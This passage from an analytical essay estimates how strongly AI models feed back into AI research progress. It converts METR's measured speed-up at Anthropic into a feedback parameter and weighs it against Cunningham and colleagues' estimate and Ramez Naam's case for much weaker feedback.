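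The sum that gives a small loop's ceiling also gives the size of a lasting speed-up. While k is constant and below 1, progress eventually settles at

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

times the pace it would have had without feedback.

| k | Long-run pace while other inputs keep growing | If other inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | Progress slows down |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Progress slows down |
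| 0.75 | 4 times | Progress slows down |
| 0.9 | 10 times | Progress slows down |
| Above 1 | Keeps rising | Progress keeps speeding up |

A speed-up of 1.9 times corresponds to a k of 0.47, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to 0.33 to 0.64. The figure of 0.47 is close to Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.56. But the conversion assumes that feedback caused the whole speed-up, that there was no feedback before, and that the pace has settled. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because one measurement of the pace can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, which would also pass through 1.9.

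The direct test would be to stop adding people and chips and see whether progress still accelerated, but a company competing for customers has little reason to try this. A more practical test is to estimate how much of the progress came from growth in those inputs and subtract it, but this requires figures that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

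Totals for the whole industry can mislead too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Higher revenue does pay for more computing power, but the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

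### Naam's case for much weaker feedback

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same thing by strength as Cunningham's group, his figures imply that k is between 0.1 and 0.2 and the long-run speed-up is between 1.1 and 1.25 times. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a similar speed-up for 2026, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

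Naam also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If models aren't getting better at the work AI researchers do, rising scores on other tests are weak evidence about feedback. But models could still speed up the company's research by making it faster to code and run experiments, even if they made no progress on tasks that depend on judgement.

A more serious problem with his curve fits is that he made them before METR published its assessment. A curve fitted to public models leaves out the unreleased ones, which provide the best evidence of acceleration. The last few points in a noisy series also have little influence on a long-run trend, so a curve can fit well even while the pace is changing. METR's estimate has the opposite weakness, because it relies heavily on those few points.

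The two positions can both be right about Anthropic only if most of its acceleration has causes other than AI. Tadepalli's correction narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. If AI accounts for slightly under half of a 90% increase in pace, AI makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, which corresponds to a k of about 0.3. That is still above Naam's range, though the lowest of METR's alternative analyses, at 1.1, would fall within it.

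### What the small loops would have predicted

Anthropic's progress on the index sped up, contrary to what one would expect from small loops. In most of those loops, the second or third round gained much less than the first. If Anthropic had followed that pattern, each new model would have been a smaller advance than the last or would have taken longer to build.

This mismatch counts against reading plateaus as a forecast for AI companies, but it doesn't show that the companies' feedback is strong. Suppose each gain in a small loop is 0.47 times the one before, the same as the k calculated from METR's figure. The loop will make about 95% of its total gain in four rounds and level off at 1.9 times its first gain. In a company whose other inputs keep growing, feedback of the same strength makes progress 1.9 times as fast as it would be without feedback, year after year. The small loop levels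 off because it gets only one push from outside, whereas the company gets a new one with every delivery of chips and every group of new employees.

The ratios measured in small loops are not estimates of a company's k, since few of those loops made any system better at AI research. But the example shows that equally weak feedback can produce a plateau in a small loop and an acceleration in a company. Anthropic's record is therefore compatible with a k well below 1, and also with a k that is rising towards 1. METR's note on the economics paper says that its authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
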